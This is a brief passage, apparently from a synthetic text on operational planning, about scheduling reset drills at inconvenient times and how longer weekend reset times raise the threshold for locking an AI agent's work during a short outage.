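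A company should run some of these drills at inconvenient times. If a reset takes two hours on a weekday but nine on a Sunday night, the threshold for locking during a six-minute outage rises from 21v to 91v. The company might then use automatic recovery for more of the agent's work on weekends, or keep someone on call who can do the reset.
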